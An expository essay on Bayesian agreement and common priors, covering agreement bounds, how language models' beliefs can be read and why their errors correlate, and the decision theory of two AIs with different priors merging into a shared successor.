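Evidence does most to bring agents' beliefs together when the same kind of event happens repeatedly and they agree about what it indicates. It does much less for an event that happens only once. If a coin will be tossed once and then melted down, the result comes too late to help Ann and Bob decide how to bet. They may have related evidence, such as tosses of similar coins, but they can disagree about how similar those coins are. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point about economic policy. An economist can learn how often other studies found that similar policies worked, but needs to know whether this particular policy will work.

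Agents can also keep disagreeing about actions that nobody takes. AIXI's fear of disobeying persists because the agent never disobeys. Acemoglu and colleagues note that players in repeated games can keep different beliefs about what would happen in situations that never arise, and some superstitions persist for this reason. Ann and Bob could sometimes settle such a dispute by trying the action, but if one of them expects a disaster, they will also disagree about whether the experiment is worth the risk.

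Hanson's two astronomers might disagree about whether the universe continues beyond anything they could ever observe. If two programs print the same observations forever and differ only in what they describe further out, every observation multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the odds between them never change. If one program is ten bits shorter on Bob's machine, he will always favor it by 1,024 to 1, even if the two are equally long on Ann's.

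## Two AI systems that can read each other's internals

You can find a universal learner's prior by looking up which reference machine it uses. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob are trained neural networks, such as large language models. Each can copy the other's files, run the copy on any input and record every intermediate number. They can also read each other's training data and training logs. But it isn't obvious where in all this either of them would find a prior.

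### What could count as a network's prior

A neural network consists of a list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each *token*, or piece of text, that might come next. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs by some measure, such as how much probability the model gave to the text that followed. Nobody writes down a list of states with a probability for each, and adjusting the weights is not conditioning.

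One can still attribute a prior to a network, in at least three ways:

- Ann could ask Bob how likely a coin is to be weighted before she shows him any tosses. His answer would be a prior relative to the tosses, but a posterior relative to his training data.
- She could study what his training procedure favours. If she repeated it many times, with different random weights and different data, she would learn which predictions it tends to produce when the data leave a question open.
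- She could look for a prior that would reproduce all of Bob's answers by conditioning, whether or not anything like it exists inside him.

There may be no prior that reproduces all of Bob's answers. Suppose his probability that the coin is weighted is 0.5 before a toss, 0.7 after seeing heads and 0.6 after seeing tails. If he updated by conditioning, his probability before the toss would be a weighted average of the two possible probabilities afterwards. It would then lie between 0.6 and 0.7, so no prior fits these numbers.

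Only the tendencies of the training procedure predate the network's data. Two networks trained by the same procedure would share them, even if they had trained on different text and now disagreed about almost everything. A defender of the Harsanyi doctrine could say that the text is evidence, so the networks differ only in their information. Aaronson resists this sort of description in *The Complexity of Agreement*. He thinks a Sunday school teacher is partly setting five-year-olds' priors, rather than giving them evidence on which they condition a shared prior over possible religions. Training may be more like this than like watching coin tosses. Ann also can't condition on Bob's training data as she would on a toss she had missed. Someone would have to train her on it, which would change her weights.

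### Reading a model's beliefs

The simplest way to find out what probability a model assigns to a claim is to ask it. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, refines this by asking for a two-digit number and averaging over all hundred possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. Repeating the measurement changes the result by less than 0.005. The method precisely measures what a model is disposed to say, but that number need not affect anything else the model does.

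A *linear probe* is a simple formula that classifies statements as true or false from a network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers fit the formula to activations recorded for many statements that people have labelled true or false. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared probes with written answers for 15 open-weight models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. They set the thresholds so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. On average, two models both accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims in their written answers, while their probes both accepted 9.1 percent. The activations therefore contained some information that the answers left out.

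The same experiments give a reason to doubt that models always have a coherent belief to read. Gorbett and colleagues presented statements in opposite pairs, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. When two models both accepted a false statement in their written answers, they also both accepted its true opposite in 30 to 78 percent of cases. No probability function gives more than one half to each of two statements that can't both be true.

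Neither method recovers anything like a table of states and prior probabilities. A probe evaluates one statement at a time and doesn't show how the model would respond to new evidence. Access to every weight therefore falls well short of full transparency, which requires each network to understand what it reads.

### Predicting an agent that is predicting you

Even if Ann could interpret Bob perfectly, her prior would still have to cover what he will do, which may depend on what he expects her to do. If she tries to find out by running a copy of Bob, the copy may start running a copy of Ann, and so on without end.

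Storage is another problem, which Aaronson raises and leaves open. If each agent has *n* bits of memory, that memory can be in 2^*n* different states, and an agent would seem to need more than *n* bits to reason about all the states the other's memory could be in. Aaronson replies that only a small part of either memory bears on any one topic. Further levels of beliefs about beliefs also tend to stop adding information quickly.

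If Ann learns by conditioning, she can count on learning to predict Bob when her prior gives a positive probability to the way he actually behaves. This condition is known as a *grain of truth*. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its prior does not cover an environment that contains a second AIXI. Restricting the prior to a smaller class of environments doesn't help, because working out the best response to the whole class usually takes more computation than any environment in it can perform. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the problem as finding beliefs for every player that give a nonzero probability to the other players' best strategies.

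The solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", even if the program itself calls the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below *p*, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is wrong, because the program always does the opposite. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. The same thing happens when Ann and Bob each choose a side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match while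 Bob wins if they differ. Neither can outguess the other, so both choose at random.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) considers all the environments that programs with access to such an oracle can produce. A Bayesian agent with a prior over these environments is itself a program with access to the oracle, so some of the environments contain other agents of the same kind. This holds for any prior whose weights a program can approximate from below. Ann and Bob can therefore have different priors and still have a grain of truth about each other. They must consult the same oracle, however, and since there can be more than one, this requirement builds in some coordination. No program can fully replace the oracle, but, as the 2025 paper's title indicates, a program can compute a series of approximations to its answers that converges.

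AIXI also stands outside its environment, in that it treats its own actions as free choices and never predicts them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives its agents a prior over whole universes that contain the agents and their actions. Some of those universes must then have inhabitants who use the same prior. The paper achieves this with an oracle that answers questions about the prior, and proves that such an oracle exists. Such an agent can be unsure of its own next action, and can take that action as evidence about what similar agents will do. But the construction starts by fixing one set of weights over universes for all the agents it is designed to accommodate, so it assumes their common prior instead of deriving it.

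### The cost of reaching agreement

Agents who share a prior still need time to reach agreement, but Aaronson found that the conversation Aumann's theorem seems to require isn't absurdly long. He had suspected that it might be, and that this explained why honest people disagree. Suppose two agents take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. After at most 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as measured by their shared prior. To come within 0.1 with probability 0.9, they need at most 1,000 messages, however much either of them knows.

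The proof tracks the average square of an agent's estimate. When Bob hears Ann's estimate, he forms a new one from everything hers conveyed and his own evidence. The average square of his new estimate then exceeds that of hers by the average squared gap between the two. As long as the gap is more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so the number of such messages is limited. A similar bound holds if the agents report only whether their estimates are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with the current estimate of a listener who shares the prior but has no private evidence.

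In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob says there is a 5 percent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, after hearing this, says 90 percent. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 percent on average, rather than the compromise she might expect in a real conversation.

Agents that reach agreement in this way can stay close for many steps and then be far apart at the next. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that they remain close and become accurate if their evidence satisfies a condition called rectangle substitutes, which means roughly that each piece of evidence adds less the more one already has.

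Computation is a greater obstacle than communication. To form an estimate, an agent has to average over every state it still considers possible, and there may be far too many to do this. Aaronson's agents instead sample states at random and add a little noise to their messages, so that no one who saw the evidence and the transcript could tell them from perfect Bayesians. The number of samples doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With both tolerances, δ and ε, set to 0.1, the exponent is around a billion. If Ann and Bob could read each other's records, they wouldn't need the thousand messages, but they would still have to work out what the combined evidence implies.

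Limited computation can also make agents disagree when their priors and evidence are the same. Suppose Ann and Bob want to know whether a 300-digit number is prime but have time only for rough tests. After her test, Ann assigns a probability of 0.9 that it is prime, while Bob assigns 0.3 after his. Different observations of the world can't explain their disagreement, because the number is prime in every possible state of the world or in none. Hanson discussed such agents in 2003, calling them "Bayesian wannabes". They try to estimate what a perfect Bayesian would believe but make errors. According to *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), he showed that their disagreements come from their computational limits and not from differences in information. He argued that if two wannabes satisfy some simple consistency conditions and knowingly disagree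 about anything, they must also disagree about how large the errors of one of them are on average. That average is the same in every state, so evidence about the world is irrelevant to it.

Transparency helps with this kind of disagreement because Ann can run Bob's test as well as her own. She then has to decide how much to trust each test. With unlimited time she could check the number directly. Otherwise, her trust in each test works much like a prior, and Bob may trust the tests differently.

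### Many agents without a common prior

Nayebi extends Aaronson's analysis to *N* agents who want to agree on *M* questions and need not start with a common prior. Each question has up to *D* possible states. Nayebi proves that the agents reach agreement after a number of messages proportional to at most

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²).

For two agents and one question, with both tolerances at 0.1, the second term is about 1.3 million. The first term, 4*D*, is new, since Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on the number of states, *D*. If a state consists of the answers to thirty yes-or-no questions, 4*D* is over four billion.

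Nayebi also shows that some cases require at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits, whatever method the agents use. If each bit of a message can shift the odds only by a limited factor, and the agents agree by first finding a common prior, the requirement also grows with *D* times the distance between their priors. The agents again need far more computation than communication. Even when two agents share a prior and consider one question with tolerances of one half, Nayebi's bound on the number of sampling and evaluation steps has about 19 trillion digits. That bound describes what one particular method might need, so a better method could take fewer steps.

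The analysis assumes that agents report honestly and that everyone knows which states each agent can tell apart. The agents exchange estimates until some common prior fits all their posteriors, and then reason from that prior. The proof requires that, while they disagree, one of them will soon receive a surprising message and rule out more states. This fails for two transparent agents who have pooled their evidence and assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to a coin landing heads. Each can predict everything the other will say, so neither rules out any states and no common prior ever fits. The result can therefore apply only to agents who still have something to learn from one another. Even then, the prior they find may be one that none of them started with, as in Hellman's eight-state example.

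### Calibration in place of a prior

The forecasting procedure of Collina and colleagues, which relies on a record of outcomes instead of a common prior, works like this for two forecasters:

1. Each day brings a new case. Ann sees some facts about it and Bob sees others.
2. Ann states a probability. Bob replies with his own, which may take hers into account.
3. They continue in turn until two successive forecasts are within ε of each other.
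4. Both learn what happened and use it to adjust how they forecast on later days.

Each forecaster must be calibrated given the other's last forecast, as in the earlier example of the doctor and the model. An efficient algorithm can turn any existing predictor into one that approximately meets this condition, whoever its partner is. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets it automatically, but two Bayesians with different priors may not. For example, if Ann always gives a 0.6 chance of heads and Bob always gives 0.4 for the same long series of coin flips, at most one of them is calibrated, and we can tell which, if either, by counting the heads.

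With both tolerances at 0.1, the two need at most 2,000 rounds on nine days in ten. The proof of this limit requires a record on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days long, or about a billion days here. That is far too many for a doctor, but perhaps not for two programs that make millions of forecasts a day. If the parties only need to agree on what to do, they can exchange recommended actions and finish within about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 here. The method also extends to larger groups, as long as one member is calibrated with each of the others and they are calibrated with that member.

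*Collaborative Prediction* applies the results to two Bayesians who share a correct prior and discuss a single case. Whatever that prior is, their conversation leads to forecasts at least as accurate as those from the best linear formula that uses both agents' data.

### Experiments with language models

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on mazes in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. Two copies of a model saw the same six-by-six maze, each with a different half of the squares hidden, and had to choose each move together. They exchanged either their preferred move or a probability for every move. In theory, probabilities should work better. In a simplified problem in the paper, each probability conveys one new piece of evidence, while preferred moves never convey more than the first.

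Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4-mini, attempted 30 mazes ten times each. For three of the four, stating probabilities worked no better than stating moves. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities before passing them on, and after four rounds the average success rate was at least twice as high. Part of this gain had little to do with exchanging evidence, because the right move was down or right 97 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, replacing any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better.

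Shi and colleagues also let two of the models pass on their entire responses, including their reasoning. The models couldn't make use of the extra information, and their success rate fell almost to zero, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 percent of the mazes when it saw the whole map.

Models often end up with similar opinions. Across 315 runs in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), the agents' final opinions had an average standard deviation of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the prompts specified how much weight the agents should give their own opinion, so some of this convergence followed from the instructions. Models may also say they agree before their internals have changed much. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) finds that agreement in models' internal representations lags behind the agreement they express.

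Dhayalkar measured how eight models change their stated probabilities after reading another agent's opinion. The 73,080 exchanges covered 45 claims, some true and some popular myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. The models regularly moved to a probability outside the range between the two opinions, and sometimes away from the other agent's. Bayesians don't simply average opinions either, as the example of two agents who both privately tossed heads showed, but Dhayalkar treats this as a breakdown because classical theories of consensus assume that people average.

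The models' steady drift in one direction is harder to justify. By the reflection principle, a Bayesian can't expect a conversation to raise or lower its probability for a claim on average. Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. With four of the eight models, the populations became confident of false claims, and it made almost no difference who talked to whom. All eight models have nine billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold for much larger systems.

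### Shared training and shared reasons

Two models that reasoned well from separate evidence would have no particular tendency to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An inspector with access to both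 models' histories could find out whether a link existed.

These numbers don't prove that shared training data caused the errors. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and independent students would pick them too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, and the paper points to attractive but mistaken options. Whatever the cause, a majority vote of 15 models was right less often than the best single model, 84.3 percent of the time compared with 90.5 percent, although for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

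Interpreting forecasts requires even more care. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because every forecaster's error depends on the same outcome. If three forecasters gave every question a probability of one half, their errors would be perfectly correlated, and all three might be reasonable.

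Models can also agree because they consult the same source. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents picked the same result in 92 percent of matches. Their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting market's. All four had the same good reason for their forecasts, so a second agent's agreement added almost no evidence to the first's forecast.

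Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how much such overlap matters. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each model misjudges 20 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, and a claim starts at even odds. The last column shows the odds that the claim is true once both models have accepted it.

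| Correlation of errors | Both accept a false claim | Odds that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 16 to 1 |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | about 8 to 1 |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | about 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 4 to 1 |

The two middle correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found with one type of probe, 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Choosing a second model from another family therefore helps only a little. In their data, it lowered the rate at which both models accepted a false claim from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, but with another type of probe the rate rose slightly. *TRACE* (2026) likewise treats consensus among models built from a common base as weak evidence, and notes that Aumann's result is assumed, not proven, to apply to debates between language models.

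Full transparency would let Ann check where Bob's agreement comes from instead of relying on average correlations. When they accept the same claim, she could look up which training documents they have in common, then train a copy of Bob without them. If the copy no longer accepts the claim, Bob's agreement probably came from material she had already learned from. If the copy still accepts it because of documents she has never seen, his agreement is new evidence for her. Retraining a large model to check one opinion would take a great deal of compute.

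## Two AIs deciding whether to merge

Suppose Ann and Bob are AIs that want different things, have read each other completely and still have different priors. They could trade, but each would have to make sure the other kept its promises. They could also merge, by building a successor together and handing it everything they control. People can't easily do this, though parents do pass their property to children who partly share their values, usually as late as they can. Wei Dai had suggested that AIs might find merging more efficient than trading, and then described a case in which different priors get in the way (*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, 2008).

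Two AIs, Ann and Bob, find an alien safe with a combination lock. Tomorrow they can try the lock for one dollar per try. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and could otherwise use the dollar for something worth 2 units. Ann is 90 percent sure of one combination and Bob is 90 percent sure of another, only because their priors differ. They must decide today whether to merge. If they don't, whoever opens the safe keeps the contents.

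If they stay apart, each tries its own combination and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units, which is better than 2. If they merge into a successor that averages their priors, it gives each combination a probability of 0.45. A try is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the successor keeps both dollars. Ann and Bob can predict this, and both refuse to merge. (Dai's 0.45 assumes that each AI gives the other's combination no chance. If each gave it the whole of the remaining 10 percent, the average would be 0.5 and a try would be worth 1.5, which is still too little.)

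The successor has a point, because the two combinations can't both be right. Under any single prior, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the two tries together cost 4 units and return at most 3 on average. No single opinion about the lock would justify making both tries. Ann and Bob both want them to go ahead only because they disagree about the lock.

### If they had the same prior

If Ann and Bob shared a prior, they would know roughly what kind of successor to build. Call a list of outcomes with probabilities that everyone accepts a lottery. Suppose two parties and their joint representative all maximise expected utility, and the representative is indifferent between two lotteries whenever both parties are. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the representative's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, plus a constant.

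Each lottery gives Ann and Bob an expected utility each. If two lotteries give them the same pair of expected utilities, both are indifferent between the lotteries, so the representative must be too. Its valuation of a lottery can therefore depend only on that pair. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages their values for Ann, for Bob and for the representative, and only a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities (plus a constant) preserves these averages. If the representative must also prefer whatever both parties prefer, neither weight can be negative.

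Ann and Bob would then only have to agree on the weights. Another of Dai's examples shows that this can be difficult. One AI wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips, the other wants at least 60 percent turned into staples, and neither cares about anything else. Suppose a successor could achieve the first goal with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7. If it adds their utilities with equal weights, it will always make paperclips, so the staple AI won't agree to the merger.

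A fair coin toss between the goals might satisfy both AIs, giving them success chances of 0.4 and 0.35. But the successor values the coin toss at 0.75 and paperclips at 0.8. No agent that maximises expected utility can rank a coin toss between two options above both of them. The AIs can avoid this problem by tossing the coin first and then building a successor with only the winner's goal, if the loser can't back out. The problem doesn't depend on their priors, since both AIs could agree on every probability.

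### Why one prior cannot serve both

When the parties' beliefs differ, one might try to combine their beliefs into one prior and their values into one utility function. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied procedures in which the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. If all members had the same belief, the group had to adopt it. The procedure also had to be Pareto optimal, so the group could never choose an option if, by the members' own beliefs, another would suit some member better and no member worse. They proved that only a procedure that takes the group's beliefs from a single member can meet these conditions.

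In the example of the safe, suppose the successor is considering a plan that affects only Ann, in which it spends her dollar on trying her combination. Ann wants this and Bob doesn't mind, so the successor should approve. It should also approve at any other price Ann would be willing to pay. If it gave her combination a probability of only 0.8, it would turn down a try that cost 85 percent of what the contents were worth, although Ann would want it. To avoid ever overruling her, it must give her combination a probability of at least 0.9. By the same argument, it must give Bob's at least 0.9. The successor can't hold both probabilities, because they add up to 1.8. It can avoid this contradiction only by giving one of the AIs no weight.

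Philippe Mongin proved a more general theorem in 1995 for people who satisfy Savage's axioms. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) explains that a group's preferences can't usually satisfy both these axioms and the Pareto principle if its members differ in beliefs and values. With a weak version of the principle, the group has to copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. With a strong version, no such group preferences exist. Most writers on the subject have responded by keeping the axioms and giving up the Pareto principle.

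Giving the successor a set of priors doesn't solve the problem either. For example, it might keep both Ann's prior and Bob's, add up the two utilities, and act only when both priors recommend it. By either prior, the two tries take 4 units and return 2.7, so the successor would still reject them, overruling both AIs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves an impossibility theorem for a broad class of preferences, including ones that can take members' beliefs into account more flexibly. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second condition to the Pareto principle: whenever the group considers one option at least as good as another, at least one member must agree. Under both conditions, the group can give weight to all its members only if they share a single prior.

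### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Mongin argues that the Pareto principle is at fault, because it treats every unanimous preference alike. In one of his examples, a small, traditional country can have a bridge built to its fast-growing neighbour at no cost. Some of its people want the old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is mistaken about what it will do. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and thinks it gives an outside observer no reason to favour the bridge.

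Spurious unanimity is easy to produce. Suppose Ann prefers outcome *c* to outcome *d*, and Bob prefers *d* to *c*. Ann thinks event *E* will probably happen, and Bob thinks it probably won't. Both will prefer the plan "*c* if *E* happens, otherwise *d*" to the plan "*d* if *E* happens, otherwise *c*". Under Savage's axioms, there are infinitely many such plans whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

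*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. If each is 85 percent sure he will win, he expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. If both thought the duel was an even match, each would expect −2.

Gilboa and his co-authors propose requiring society to respect unanimity only when the members agree about the relevant probabilities. As in Harsanyi's theorem, if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. They prove that society meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with probability weights that sum to 1.

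A condition about agreed probabilities also determines what society believes when its members disagree. The proof starts with an event to which everyone gives a probability of one half. Every member is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting it if it doesn't, so society must be indifferent too, and must also give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof combines events on which the members disagree into events on which they agree, and shows that society's probabilities must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

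The condition does not apply to the two tries at the safe, because Ann and Bob disagree about what will happen. The successor can therefore average their priors and keep both dollars.

Agreement on probabilities can also mislead when people have private information. In an example from Mongin, one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own, and put it back. Someone who has drawn white gives a probability of 0.1 that the total number of white draws is even, because the other person would have to have drawn white too. If both say 0.1, an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Averaging their probabilities would still give 0.1. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the restricted condition can make society follow a unanimous preference that every member would drop after pooling their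 information. This objection doesn't apply to Ann and Bob, because they have already pooled theirs.

A later proposal gives unanimity more scope. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, count a change as an improvement if everyone it affects prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all prefer it, even if none of them holds that belief. In one of their examples, an inventor who is 90 percent sure of her start-up asks an investor for a million dollars in return for half of the profit. The investor gives the company only a 30 percent chance of success, but success would bring in ten million, so he accepts. Either person's probability would justify the deal for both, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

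The two tries at the safe fail this test together. Ann and Bob would each want to try only if the shared belief gave their own combination a probability above 2/3, and it can't do that for both combinations. Each try passes on its own, since Ann's belief justifies hers and Bob's justifies his, which may be why neither AI sees anything wrong with its own plan.

A successor that averages beliefs has a further problem, which *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates with another version of the duel. The first gentleman may be stronger, the second may be stronger, or they may be equally strong but the second may have a better weapon.

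| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Suppose everyone learns that the second gentleman doesn't have a better weapon. Conditioning the average on this gives a probability of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, that the first gentleman is the stronger. But averaging the gentlemen's probabilities after each has conditioned gives about 0.72. With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the group should fight if the probability is 0.83 but not if it is 0.72.

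Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group can avoid this conflict only by combining beliefs geometrically. In the simplest case, it multiplies the two probabilities of each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The order of averaging and conditioning then makes no difference. This would be useful for a successor that keeps learning, but it wouldn't persuade Ann and Bob to merge, because any method that treats them alike gives their combinations equal probabilities. Neither combination can then have a probability above one half, so a try is worth at most 1.5.

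All these restrictions on unanimity address what an outside observer or a society should endorse, but Ann and Bob are deciding whether to give up their independence. Ann can accept that her agreement with Bob is spurious and still expect 2.7 from acting alone, compared with 2 from a successor that keeps both dollars. She will consent only if the successor offers something she considers worthwhile.

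### A successor that keeps both priors

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) derived what such a successor would have to do. A policy specifies the successor's action after every possible sequence of observations. It is Pareto optimal if no change would make one party better off without making the other worse off, with each party judging by its own beliefs. The derivation takes three steps.

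1. Each policy corresponds to a pair of numbers, Ann's expected utility by her beliefs and Bob's by his. The successor can also choose randomly between policies at the start, which allows any average of their pairs. The possible pairs therefore form a convex shape.
2. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this shape. For every point on that edge, there are weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, neither of them negative, such that the point has the highest possible value of *w*₁ times Ann's number plus *w*₂ times Bob's.
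3. Each number is a sum over what the successor might observe. What it does after observing *o* affects only the part of each sum that belongs to *o*. So after observing *o*, it must choose the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁ × *P*₁(*o*) × *E*₁(*U*₁ | *o*, *a*) + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*o*) × *E*₂(*U*₂ | *o*, *a*).

Here *P*₁(*o*) is the probability that Ann's prior gave to the observation, and *E*₁(*U*₁ | *o*, *a*) is her expected utility by her own updated beliefs. The terms with a 2 are Bob's. (When the observations also depend on the successor's earlier actions, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are probabilities given those actions.)

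The successor therefore judges Ann's interests by Ann's beliefs and Bob's interests by Bob's. It also gives more weight to whoever better predicted what it has seen. Suppose the weights start equal, and an event occurs that Ann had given a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.3. Ann's weight is now three times Bob's, since the ratio is 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.3. If the same thing keeps happening and neither changes their prediction, the ratio keeps growing.

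| Observations that Ann predicted at 0.9 and Bob at 0.3 | Ann's weight | Bob's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but it changes how much the successor cares about each party's goals. If Ann and Bob had the same prior, they would always give the same probability to whatever happened, and the weights would never change. Harsanyi's weighted sum is this special case.

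Critch compares the moving weights to a bet. Suppose Ann and Bob (he calls them Alice and Bob) own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Ann is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Ann the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27. If one person's weight is more than twice the other's, the robot always gives that person the whole cake. Otherwise, it can do no better than always halving the cake.

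Mongin's theorem doesn't rule out this successor, because the successor doesn't have one prior and one utility function that are independent of each other. It still acts like an ordinary Bayesian with the strange belief that a hidden coin, weighted by *w*₁ and *w*₂, decided whether Ann or Bob is right about both the facts and what is worth pursuing. Critch calls the coin a fiction, because it ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about which goals are correct. Dai's conclusion that rational AIs might agree to merge only into an "irrational" one therefore holds only if one insists on separating the successor's beliefs from its goals.

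At the safe, such a successor would approve Ann's try based on her beliefs and Bob's try based on his, and both would expect 2.7, just as if they had stayed apart. It can do better, because a second try is pointless once the safe is open. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whose combination to try first, and gives the contents and any unspent dollar to the AI whose combination works. If Ann's combination is tried first, she expects 0.9 × (3 + 2) = 4.5. If it is tried second, she expects 2.7, because she is sure that Bob's will fail. On average she expects 3.6, and so does Bob, so both prefer merging to staying apart.

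The two AIs expect a total of 7.2 units, each judging by its own prior. Under any single prior, the same arrangement is worth at most 4, which is what their two dollars were worth before they touched the lock. The merger makes their agreement more attractive to both of them, even though the agreement is no less spurious than before.

### What the loser thinks afterwards

Both parties expect to gain from the moving weights, so at least one may be disappointed. In the example where Ann gives an event 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.3, her weight will be 0.75 if it happens and 0.125 if it doesn't. She expects her weight to average about 0.69 by her own probabilities, and Bob expects the same for his weight by his.

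The losses can be severe. In the earlier example, Ann gives a coin a 0.6 chance of landing heads and Bob gives it a 0.4 chance, and here each is certain of their number. Their successor watches 100 tosses, of which 60 land heads. Each head multiplies the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5, so her weight is now about 3,300 times his. If both value every doubling of their resources equally, the successor divides resources in proportion to the weights. Bob is left with about 0.03 percent, even if the coin has no bearing on anything else that either of them wanted.

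Bob is certain that the coin has a 0.4 chance of heads, so he considers the result bad luck and would like to start again with equal weights. Ann would refuse. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a cleaner version of the theorem and point out that such contracts help only if the parties will still uphold them once the implicit bets are settled. If Ann expects Bob to break the agreement after losing, his promise to share the cake according to its colour is worth little to her.

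A complete merger is safer in this respect than a contract, because Bob has handed over everything he could fight with. The successor also has no motive to reopen the agreement, because continuing the policy is always the best choice by its current weights. But Critch and Russell note that in practice the people or institutions an agent represents usually continue to exist and may still have some control over it. The same could be true of AIs that keep copies of themselves or some of their resources.

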